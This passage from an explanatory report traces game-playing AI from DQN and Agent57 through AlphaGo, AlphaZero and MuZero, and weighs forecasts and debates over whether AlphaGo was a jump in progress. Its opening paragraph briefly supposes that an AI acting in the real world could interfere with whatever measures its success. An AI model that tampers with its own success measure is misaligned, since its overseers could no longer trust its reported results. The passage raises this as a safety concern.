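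His worry about such AI predated the Atari work. The first edition of his textbook, in 1994, included the question of what would happen if the field succeeded, and the open letter on AI safety that he drafted came out in January 2015, a month before the *Nature* paper. He used DQN mainly to explain the danger of giving a powerful system the wrong goal. He thought it would be relatively easy to prove that DQN could never change its goal of increasing the score. It also could not cheat by tampering with the console, because it could act only inside the game. A system that acted in the real world might be able to interfere with whatever measured its success, and it would be harder to prove that it never would. Russell preferred to have machines infer from people's behaviour what they want. Other researchers later trained Atari agents on human judgments instead of the score.

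Brundage was more interested in how fast the programs improved. He estimated that Atari programs had been roughly as good as humans only for a short time, around 2014 and 2015. By March 2016, the median score across games was well above 100% of the human baseline and the mean was about 600%. He concluded from these and other results that human level is not a natural stopping point for AI.

The conclusion is sound, but the averages make the point at which programs passed human level look more clear-cut than it was. A few games with enormous scores, such as Breakout, pull up the mean, and a program can have a median above 100% even if it learned nothing in some games. The date also depends on the human baseline, and would have been later if programs had been compared with an expert instead of a tester with two hours' practice.

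### Agent57

By 2020, the usual test set had 57 games. MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo, had passed the human baseline on 51 of them, and another DeepMind system, R2D2, on 52. These systems often failed to learn anything in the remaining games, which were the hardest. Other systems had improved on the hard games, but without human demonstrations they did so only by getting worse at others. In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) reported the first system to beat the baseline on all 57.

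Some of the remaining games were hard for the same reason as Montezuma's Revenge. In others, such as Skiing, the reward came too late. The player races downhill through a series of gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the player's time, but the game gives its only reward at the end. A learner has to link a poor result to a gate it missed long before.

Agent57 gets around the lack of rewards by giving itself one for novelty. Its total reward at each step is

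game reward + β × novelty reward

The novelty reward is high when the agent reaches a situation unlike those it has met in the current game, and higher still if it has rarely met anything similar during training. This gives an agent that has never scored in Montezuma's Revenge a reason to enter a new room. One network learns 32 policies, each with its own β and its own discount factor γ. Policies with a high β explore, while those with a β near zero concentrate on the score. The highest discount factor is 0.9999, which preserves 91% of the value of a reward 900 decisions (about a minute) away, whereas DQN's 0.99 would preserve almost none.

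Before each game, a controller chooses which policy to use, favouring those that have recently scored well and occasionally trying another at random. Policies that explore are probably more useful early in training, and those that focus on the score more useful later. An earlier system, Never Give Up, used similar policies but gave them all equal time. It played Surround no better than at random, although R2D2 had achieved the best possible score in that game.

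A reward for novelty and a longer time horizon were enough for Agent57 to beat the baseline. Its engineers did not give it an action called "unlock the door", though it may have formed something like one inside its network. Russell's claim that a system without such a representation could never make progress was therefore at least too strong as a guide to what engineers would have to build.

That baseline was still the modest one from the tester, and Badia and colleagues acknowledged that it might underestimate what people can do. Agent57 learned each game separately, as DQN had, but needed far more practice than DQN. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 averaged about 3,100 points in the game Alien after 1 billion frames and about 253,000 after 90 billion, which is some 47 years of continuous play. A newer agent in the same paper, MEME, averaged about 41,000 after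 200 million frames, roughly the 38 days of play that DQN had spent on each game.

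## How did AlphaGo and its successors work?

DQN acted without looking ahead. AlphaGo, which DeepMind built soon afterwards, combined neural networks with a search of the game tree. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones stay in place unless the opponent surrounds and captures them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Why Go resisted older methods

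A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That makes roughly 250^150 ≈ 10^360 possible sequences for Go and 35^80 ≈ 10^124 for chess. No computer could search all of either, but a chess program can stop after a few moves and rely on its evaluation function, which mostly counts pieces. A Go program that looked only four turns ahead would already face 250^4, or 3.9 billion, continuations, compared with 1.5 million in chess. It would also have no simple way to tell who was winning at that point, because every stone is worth the same and whether a group of stones survives may depend on a fight that ends fifty moves later.

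Programmers replaced the evaluation function with rollouts. In a rollout, the program quickly plays out the rest of the game with random or nearly random moves and records who wins. Averaging the results of many rollouts gives a usable estimate of how good the position is, although a single rollout is almost useless. This was enough for superhuman backgammon and Scrabble, but in Go it produced only weak amateur play.

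Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which researchers introduced for Go in 2006, uses rollouts more efficiently. The program builds a tree that at first contains only the current position, and it repeats the same four steps thousands of times:

1. It follows the tree downward, preferring moves that have done well so far but sometimes trying neglected ones.
2. At the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
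3. It plays a rollout from there to the end of the game.
4. It adds the result to the running average of every move on the path.

The search simulates promising moves more often, so the tree grows deepest along those lines. With unlimited simulations, the search would converge on perfect play.

Go players rise through kyu grades to amateur dan grades, and professionals have a separate dan scale. GnuGo, a program that predates MCTS, had reached 5 kyu on the online Go server KGS. By 2015 the MCTS programs Crazy Stone and Zen had reached 6 dan there, a strong amateur level. They also used patterns from human games to narrow the moves they tried. According to Brundage, an experimental version of Zen that reportedly used neural networks briefly ranked at 7 dan in January 2016.

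### Training the networks

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described how DeepMind trained AlphaGo in stages. The team first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using about 29 million positions from 160,000 KGS games between players of 6 to 9 dan. The network received the board as a 19 by 19 image, with 48 numbers for each point. Some numbers recorded the stones, and others were features people had designed, such as how many stones a move would capture. The network then gave a probability for every legal move.

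After three weeks of training on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), the network chose the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier result. The team also trained a much simpler policy for rollouts. It matched the human move only 24% of the time but took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full network.

A network that imitates people learns to play typical moves, whether or not they win. In the next stage, therefore, a copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Playing only the latest version might have taught it tricks that worked on that one opponent. After each game, training changed every weight w in proportion to

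z × (rate at which log p(a|s) rises with w)

Here p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the move a that it played in position s, and z is +1 if it won the game and −1 if it lost. Training therefore makes every move in a won game more likely, including the bad ones, and every move in a lost game less likely. Over many games, bad moves appear more often in losses, so their probability falls. This stage took one day and 1.28 million games. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a 2-dan program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

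The last stage produced a value network to judge positions. The team first trained it on the human games, but it memorized them. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network could recognize the game instead of judging the position. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy network play 30 million more games against itself and took just one position from each. The two errors came out at 0.226 and 0.234, so the network was no longer memorizing. (These games bring the total far above the hundreds of thousands of self-play games that Hassabis recalled in 2026.)

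### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo put the networks inside MCTS. For each move a in a position s, the tree stores three numbers. P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and Q is the average result of those simulations, from −1 for certain defeat to +1 for certain victory. At every step down the tree, the program takes the move with the highest

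Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(total N of all moves in s) / (1 + N(s, a))

The second part is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves that the policy network rates highly and shrinks as the search simulates a move more often. In AlphaGo's first match, the constant c was 5.

Suppose a position has only two reasonable moves, A and B, and the search has run 100 simulations from it.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
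|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 80 | 0.10 | 5 × 0.8 × 10/81 = 0.494 | 0.594 |
| B | 0.2 | 20 | 0.15 | 5 × 0.2 × 10/21 = 0.476 | 0.626 |

The policy network strongly prefers A, but B has had slightly better results and comes out ahead, so the next simulation tries B. When the simulation arrives at a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and a rollout with the fast policy gives a result z of +1 or −1. AlphaGo averages the two:

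V = 0.5v + 0.5z

If v is −0.2 and the rollout ends in a loss, V is −0.1 − 0.5 = −0.6. B's average falls from 0.15 to (20 × 0.15 − 0.6)/21 = 0.114, and its bonus shrinks to 0.457, for a total of 0.571. A's total is now higher, at 0.596, so the next simulation goes back to A.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations rather than the highest average, since a move it has tried only a few times can have a high average by luck. For P, the team kept the original network that imitated people, even though the self-play version was stronger. Silver and colleagues suggested that people consider a diverse set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. The value network, however, worked better when it learned from the stronger self-play version's games.

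To measure what each part contributed, DeepMind removed parts and played the resulting programs against each other and against older programs, with five seconds per move.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo's policy network alone, with no search | 1,517 |
| Pachi | 1,298 |

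These ratings show that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs without rollouts but not without search, contrary to Brundage's claim that it did so even without MCTS. The full program won 494 of its 495 games against other programs, on more powerful hardware than most of them used. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when Crazy Stone started with four free stones.

### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

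Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the European championship three years in a row, played AlphaGo from 5 to 9 October 2015. The version he faced ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, and it won 77% of its games against the single-machine version. Despite this hardware, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

AlphaGo and Fan played one formal and one informal game each day. In the formal games, each player had an hour and then 30 seconds a move; the informal games were played at 30 seconds a move throughout. Fan chose these conditions, and both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0, the first by 2½ points and the others by resignation, while Fan won two of the five informal games. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap.

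DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, and in March AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul. By then its networks were larger, and its value network had learned from games AlphaGo had played with search, instead of games between copies of the policy network alone. The team had repeated this process several times. AlphaGo ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for neural networks. Each player had two hours, followed by three extra periods of 60 seconds. AlphaGo won the match by winning the first three games, then lost the fourth and won the fifth. Hassabis puts the audience at over 200 million.

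In the second game, AlphaGo played Black. On move 37 it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Strong players rarely did this so early, because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the edge. The professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. But about a hundred moves later, in Hassabis's account, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. David Silver, who led the research, checked the policy network's output and found that it had estimated about a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a human would play the move. AlphaGo's search had selected the move despite that low estimate.

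Lee's only win came in the fourth game, playing White. AlphaGo had built up a large area in the centre and was ahead when Lee wedged a stone between two black ones there on move 78. AlphaGo replied badly. Hassabis reported during the game that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was still about 70% at move 79 and collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several plainly bad moves and eventually resigned. The policy network had assigned Lee's move a probability of about one in ten thousand. Moves with such a low initial probability get few simulations, which probably explains why AlphaGo had no good answer ready. Professionals who studied the position later concluded that Lee's move should not have worked against the best reply.

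AlphaGo Master, an improved version, won all 60 online games it played against top professionals around New Year 2017. That May, it beat Ke Jie, then the world's highest-rated player, 3–0.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's next program learned without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, gave the reason that for some problems human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable. The full description is by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero differed from the version that beat Lee in four main ways:

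- It started from random play and trained only on games against itself.
- Its input was just the stones on the board over the last eight positions and whose turn it was, with no hand-made features.
- One network produced both the move probabilities p and the value v, in place of separate policy and value networks.
- The search used no rollouts and relied on v alone to judge new positions.

The program still used some human knowledge. Its designers gave it the exact rules, which it needed to simulate moves, and built in the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value.

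During self-play, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before every move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The share of simulations that each move received gave a second set of move probabilities, π. Training then adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, for the player to move. The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π. The third is a small penalty on large weights, which discourages memorizing.

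Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities p of 0.7 and 0.3 and predicts a result v of 0.2. The search divides its simulations between the moves in proportions π of 0.4 and 0.6. The player then wins, so the result is 1. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is −(0.4 × log 0.7 + 0.6 × log 0.3) = 0.865, using natural logarithms. If training moved p to 0.4 and 0.6, the second term would fall to 0.673, its minimum for this π. Training would also raise v toward 1.

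The network can learn from the search because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. The network produces p in a single evaluation of the position, while π comes from following hundreds of continuations and seeing which ones lead to good positions. Each update trains the network toward choosing in one evaluation the move that previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from the improved network, so it spends fewer simulations on poor moves and finds better ones, which the network then learns in turn. Samuel's checkers program had learned from its own look-ahead in a similar way, but AlphaGo Zero learned which moves to consider as well as how to score positions. The result of each finished game, z, provided a check from outside the network, because the rules alone determine who won.

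The program could have kept repeating the same few openings, so it picked the first 30 moves of each game at random, with each move's probability proportional to the number of simulations that had explored it. It also added noise to the network's probabilities at the start of every search. A newly trained network replaced the current best one in self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it.

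AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days of training. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it played that version under the conditions of the Seoul match and won 100–0, using a single machine with 4 TPUs while its opponent used 48.

Goodhill's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* reported that AlphaGo Zero had also learned on a smaller computer than the original, but the machine with 4 TPUs was the one that played the match, and training took far more hardware. At 0.4 seconds a move and perhaps 200 moves a game, the 4.9 million training games come to about 12 years of play, so finishing them in three days would take roughly 1,500 such machines running at once. Another 64 GPUs updated the network.

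To find out how much the human games had helped, the team trained an identical network on the KGS games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but within 24 hours AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player. The new network design also accounted for part of the progress. When the team compared designs on the same data, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more.

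AlphaGo Zero's play developed partly as a human learner's does. After three hours of training, it played greedily to capture stones, as beginners do. By 19 hours, its play reflected territory and which groups of stones would survive. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. But it was slow to learn ladders, chases that can run across the whole board, which are among the first things human players learn. The original AlphaGo had a hand-designed input feature for ladders.

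A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. The table gives each version's rating at five seconds a move.

| Version | Hardware in play | Elo rating | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (October 2015) | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo (March 2016) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
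| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 60–0 against professionals online |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days (2017) | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

Goodhill gives Ke Jie's rating at the time as about 3,700. The top ratings come almost entirely from games between versions of AlphaGo, which tends to inflate them. Silver and colleagues included the results against Fan and Lee in the calculation to limit this. The final version still relied heavily on search. When it only played the move its network rated highest, its rating was 3,055, more than 2,000 points lower.

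### AlphaZero and the Stockfish dispute

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess. Shogi has a larger board than chess, and players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. AlphaZero predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games are often drawn. It does not use rotations and reflections of the board, since pawns move in only one direction. It also updates one network continually, without the 55% test. Apart from the amount of exploration noise, it uses the same settings for chess, shogi and Go.

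DeepMind used the same learning procedure for all three games but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. People also had to supply each game's rules and a way to represent its moves, which for chess was a list of 4,672 possibilities.

| Game | Self-play games | Overtook the earlier program after | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
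|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 4 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | 24 million | Under 2 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 8 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

For Go, the time in the third column refers to the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. The times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than two years on one chip. Training for chess took nine hours in all.

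Stockfish, like Deep Blue, combined minimax search with an evaluation function that people had designed. It examined 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined only 80,000. Earlier chess programs based on MCTS had been much weaker than minimax programs. Silver and colleagues suggested that MCTS worked well with AlphaZero's neural network, which sometimes badly misjudged a position, because MCTS averages many evaluations and the errors partly cancel out. Minimax looks for the highest and lowest scores, so it tends to carry the worst error up to the choice of move.

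Chess programmers objected to the test conditions. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with only 1 gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, and both programs had one minute per move. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, told Chess.com that the result meant little by itself. He said the memory was far too small for so many threads, and hardly anyone had tested the program with that many. He added that the fixed time removed one of Stockfish's strengths, because its developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise when to spend extra time on a difficult position, and that the version was a year old. Others complained that it had no opening book, the prepared library of first moves that chess programs normally use. The two programs also ran on such different chips that nobody could say what equal hardware would have been.

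DeepMind's paper already contained a partial answer to the complaint about openings. AlphaZero had also played 100 games from each of the 12 most popular human openings and won those matches convincingly. These games did not address the complaints about memory and time.

The work then went through peer review, which VentureBeat described as months of revisions. For the version published in *Science* (Silver et al., 2018), DeepMind gave Stockfish 32 gigabytes of memory and each side three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move, so that Stockfish could manage its own time. Scientific American reported that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with an opening book.

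The first match corresponds to an Elo lead of about 100 points for AlphaZero, and the second to about 50. The critics were therefore right that the original conditions had probably exaggerated the margin, but AlphaZero was still clearly ahead after DeepMind corrected most of them, though the hardware still differed. In the later test, AlphaZero also won 91% of its shogi games against Elmo. The published training time for Go changed from 34 hours in the first paper to 13 days in DeepMind's later account. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its evaluation function, which made the program considerably stronger.

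### MuZero

AlphaZero needed the rules of the game to search, because it used them to work out what position each move would lead to. For many tasks outside board games, nobody can write down such rules. MuZero learns a substitute for them. A DeepMind team under Julian Schrittwieser first described MuZero in 2019 and published it in *Nature* in 2020.

MuZero has three connected networks, h, g and f:

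- s₀ = h(recent positions) turns what the program sees into a list of numbers, its internal state.
- rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ) takes a state and a move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next state.
- pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ) gives the move probabilities and the value for a state, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

To consider a move and two replies, MuZero applies h once to the actual board and then applies g once for each imagined move. It never constructs the boards those moves would produce. MCTS works much as before, but uses internal states instead of board positions.

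Training starts from a position in a finished game. MuZero runs its dynamics function, g, through the next five moves that it actually made. At each step, it is trained to match its predicted move probabilities to the search's, its predicted value to the eventual result, and its predicted reward to the one it received. The internal state has to preserve only what helps with these three predictions, so it doesn't need to look like a board and may omit details that make no difference to play.

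MuZero gets some information about the rules from the real game, which provides a list of the legal moves in the current position and the final result. When it searches ahead from that position, however, it can follow illegal moves or continue past the point where the game would have ended. It learns to give illegal moves a low probability because they never occur in the games it trains on.

MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, although it had to learn how the pieces and stones behave. The same method also achieved the highest average score of any system up to that time on Atari games, using 50 simulations per decision compared with 800 in the board games. DeepMind trained a new set of networks for each game, as it had with DQN and AlphaZero.

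## Did AlphaGo arrive earlier than the evidence suggested?

AlphaGo was probably four to seven years ahead of the earlier trend in Go programs when it beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead by late 2017. People often say that AlphaGo arrived a decade early, but few experts are on record as forecasting a ten-year wait, and several people who followed the field had expected a much shorter one.

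DeepMind helped spread the claim. When Silver and Hassabis announced the win over Fan Hui in *AlphaGo* in January 2016, they wrote that experts had predicted it would take at least another ten years for a computer to beat an elite professional, but they didn't name the experts. CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* repeated the figure shortly before the match against Lee.

### What people had forecast

People usually cite the forecast of Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. In *Wired* in May 2014, he guessed that a program might need ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap, but added that he did not like making predictions. That same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if this continued.

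Both men had reason to be cautious, because progress had recently slowed. In March 2012, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, Zen beat the 9-dan professional Takemiya Masaki by 20 points with a four-stone handicap. It also reached 6 dan on KGS. In the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), one player recalled that many had expected programs to stall after reaching the dan ranks, and said that they hadn't. Programs did stall soon afterwards, and the best were still at about 6 dan in 2015. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, who had developed a strong Go program themselves, acknowledged the slowdown in *Go-bot, go* (2014). They believed that programs would "eventually" play as well as the best humans, but gave no date.

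Other forecasts were much closer. Brundage reports that the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was one year too early. In early 2015, Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Around the same time, a gathering of game AI experts generally agreed that Google or another company could speed up progress with a concerted effort.

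Yamashita was partly lucky, because if he had repeated his calculation in 2014, the slowdown would probably have led him to a later date. Bowling and the game AI experts deserve more credit, since the experts had identified what would change the trend.

There was also public evidence that a new method worked. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey reported that a neural network trained on professional games beat GnuGo in 86% of games without any search. GnuGo was a weak opponent by then, but earlier programs had needed search to play well. The Chessprogramming wiki lists an *MIT Technology Review* article from that month whose headline said neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players. AlphaGo played Fan Hui ten months later.

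### Metaculus before and after the Fan Hui match

Forecasting websites provide a better record than interviews because they save each forecast with its date. The blog post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reports that the probability on Metaculus that a program would beat a professional rose from 30% before the Fan Hui news to 90% after it. The post presents this as evidence of how unexpected AlphaGo was.

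The 30% forecast is less pessimistic than it looks, because it was for a single year. *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015) opened on 22 December 2015 and covered only 2016. If the chance were 30% every year, the chance of a win within two years would be 1 − 0.7² = 51%. People who expected to wait a decade should have given a much lower number for 2016. But a win against any professional would have counted, which is a lower bar than beating the elite players in DeepMind's claim.

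Before the match against Lee, forecasters leaned towards AlphaGo. The crowd at Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, gave it about a 65% chance of winning the day before play began. The final figure of 98% in the site's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol in the five-game Go* (2016) is weak evidence of foresight, because the question stayed open until after AlphaGo had won the first two games.

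One forecaster on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 5% chance of beating Lee. He reasoned that Fan, who had won two informal games against AlphaGo, would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee. This was a sensible estimate of the October program's strength, but he doubted that AlphaGo would improve enough by March. DeepMind later rated the March version 595 Elo points above the October one, which implies an expected score of about 97% against it.

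Forecasters then overestimated AlphaGo. After it won the first two games, the community estimate for Metaculus' question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining* was 25%, and Lee won the fourth game.

### Yudkowsky's warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the best-known people warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. On 27 January 2016, he wrote that people sometimes asked him for signs that little time might remain before such AI arrived. He considered AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui to be one, unlike Deep Blue's victory or robotic cars.

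He described the result as at least ten years ahead of the trend in computer Go and attributed this observation to DeepMind. But DeepMind had reported experts' predictions, not a measured trend.

Most of his argument was about how AlphaGo played. People learn Go largely by intuition, which he thought was possible because the brain's learning method works on many kinds of task. A neural network had now done something similar, and DQN had already shown that one design could learn dozens of Atari games. He took this as evidence that human intelligence "is not that complicated" and that existing methods were touching on its foundations. He suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in machines' ability to write programs.

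A commenter in a discussion thread on the AlphaGo announcement objected that this argument "proves too much". When programs beat professionals at checkers and chess, people could have said that searching through many possibilities was the foundation of intelligence, and that only better heuristics were missing. The objection has some force, because a win at one game cannot by itself show which methods will work elsewhere. But Yudkowsky had a reason to treat AlphaGo differently from Deep Blue, since AlphaGo had learned to judge positions by a method that already worked on other problems. That supports his view that neural networks would go further, but it is much weaker evidence of when they would do so.

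### Brundage's adjustments

Brundage adjusted for differences in hardware, data and effort, and argued that AlphaGo looked more sudden than it was because people were comparing a very large project with very small ones.

The largest version of AlphaGo in DeepMind's tests used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Brundage could not find another Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, although Facebook's darkfmcts3 used up to 64 GPUs. DeepMind tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware at two seconds a move, and hardware alone took it from amateur to professional strength. With 48 CPUs and one GPU its rating was about 2,200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, while the largest version rated well over 3,000.

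The version that beat Fan was rated about 1,200 points above Crazy Stone. By these figures, hardware could account for about 800 of those points, though the comparison is rough because DeepMind measured the two gaps at different speeds. The comparison also doesn't show that the algorithm mattered little, because nobody had shown that Crazy Stone would have gained 800 points on the same machines. Brundage thought that would be interesting to test.

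AlphaGo also had a large team of 15 to 20 people, some of them experts in computer Go, while Facebook had one or two. Even so, Facebook's program had risen by two or three dan in a few months, to a solid 5 dan, using neural networks. Progress in computer Go was already speeding up again before DeepMind announced anything.

Brundage noted that much of AlphaGo's strength might come from DeepMind's collection of human games, and that nobody would know until DeepMind tried training without them. AlphaGo Zero later became much stronger without any human games, so adjusting for data no longer makes AlphaGo's jump look smaller.

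He also made a forecast by extending the trend from the hardware tests to about five minutes of calculation per move. This gave a rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee's level, before counting any improvements to the program. Because DeepMind was also improving it, he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. He admitted that the method was naive, since returns from hardware might shrink at higher levels, but it worked better than the intuition of the forecaster who gave AlphaGo a 5% chance.

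Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend set by small teams with small computers, and that people should have allowed for a larger effort. This fairly describes how fast the methods were improving. It is less helpful for predicting the date, which also requires predicting when a rich company will decide to spend money on the problem.

### Christiano's calculation

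A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend, and researchers often measure it by how many years that trend would have taken to produce the same gain. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual AI progress than Yudkowsky does, made this calculation for Go in their written debate in September 2021.

Christiano began with handicap stones. He said Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached 4 or 5 dan by 2012. He estimated that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan was 4 or 5 stones stronger than those programs, and that more hardware explained one of those stones. The improvement was close to the old trend. AlphaGo Zero then gained about 8 more stones. After allowing for hardware, he at first judged that gain to be five or six years ahead of schedule.

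Yudkowsky distrusted the unit of measurement. He asked what a graph of chess progress would look like in pawn handicaps, and worried that someone had searched in hindsight for a measure that made the jump look predictable. He said Elo was the obvious choice. Going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years seemed to him an enormous leap.

Christiano answered that he had used "stone" only as a name for a fixed Elo difference, about 230 points on DeepMind's scale, and that his graph of the trend was older than AlphaGo. But he also redid the calculation in Elo, and the result moved towards Yudkowsky:

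- Before AlphaGo, programs gained about 200 Elo points a year.
- AlphaGo Zero rated about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012.
- At the old rate, that gain would have taken 3,200/200 = 16 years.
- It took about 5 years, which left AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead.

He then lowered the figure of 11 years, because at least two years' worth came from more powerful hardware during play and because ratings from self-play exaggerate differences at the top. These corrections suggested 7 to 9 years. After weighing everything, he settled on about 10 and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

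The same numbers give a smaller lead for the match against Lee. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 implies that the best system of 2012 was rated about 1,985. If Lee's level was about 3,500, as Brundage assumed, programs gaining 200 points a year would have reached it around 2020, four years after AlphaGo did. Starting instead from Crazy Stone's rating of 1,929 in 2015, which accounts for the slowdown, gives about 2023. That is close to the dates Coulom and Bostrom had suggested, so their forecasts were reasonable for the programs they knew.

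Yudkowsky was right that the choice of scale matters, and it affects Bostrom's forecast too. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* assumes that professional grades are only a third of a stone apart, so that a 9-dan professional is about as strong as a notional 9-dan amateur. On that scale, a program at 6 dan was three grades short, and at one grade a year it would have closed the gap in about 2017. If every professional grade counts as a full step, the gap is about nine years. DeepMind's scale, at 230 points a stone, puts Lee almost seven stones above Crazy Stone. A forecaster could start with the same programs and rate of improvement and get anything from three to nine years, depending on the scale.

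The data behind the trend are uneven too. The graph on computer-go.info is based on public games between people and leading programs, mostly with handicaps. In 1997, for example, the program Handtalk had an 11-stone handicap against three young Taiwanese players training to become professionals and beat two of them, which put it at about 6 kyu. According to the site, players' ranks come from different national and online systems, and programs ran on anything from two-core laptops to AlphaGo's cluster.

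### The chess record

Chess is a useful comparison because its records are much better. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has tested programs on standard hardware since the 1980s, over thousands of games. In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of technological change, looked for jumps in the rating of the best program from 1984 to 2018. It found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress. The largest was equal to four years and came in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3.

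These ratings could easily miss an event like AlphaGo, because they come from tests on standard hardware, which leave out systems that ran on special chips, such as Deep Blue and AlphaZero. But including AlphaZero would have changed the chess record far less than AlphaGo Zero changed the Go record. AlphaZero led Stockfish by only about 50 to 100 points, whereas AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 3,000 points above Crazy Stone.

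Christiano attributed the difference to investment. Programmers had worked hard on chess for decades and had already found most of the improvements within reach, while very few people had worked on Go. In his summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander called AlphaGo a truly discontinuous improvement over earlier Go programs and described progress in chess as gradual. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is over whether general AI will develop more like Go or more like chess.

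Even in Go, progress was slow overall. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimated that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level, which they had passed by 1987, to superhuman play in 2017. The last stretch, from strong amateur to superhuman, took about two years.

### Later game forecasts and general AI

In 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about when AI would reach various milestones, including several in games. The dates below come from the median number of years researchers gave for a 50% chance of success.

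| Task | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best humans | About 2019 | Late: Metaculus forecasters later expected it in 2026 |
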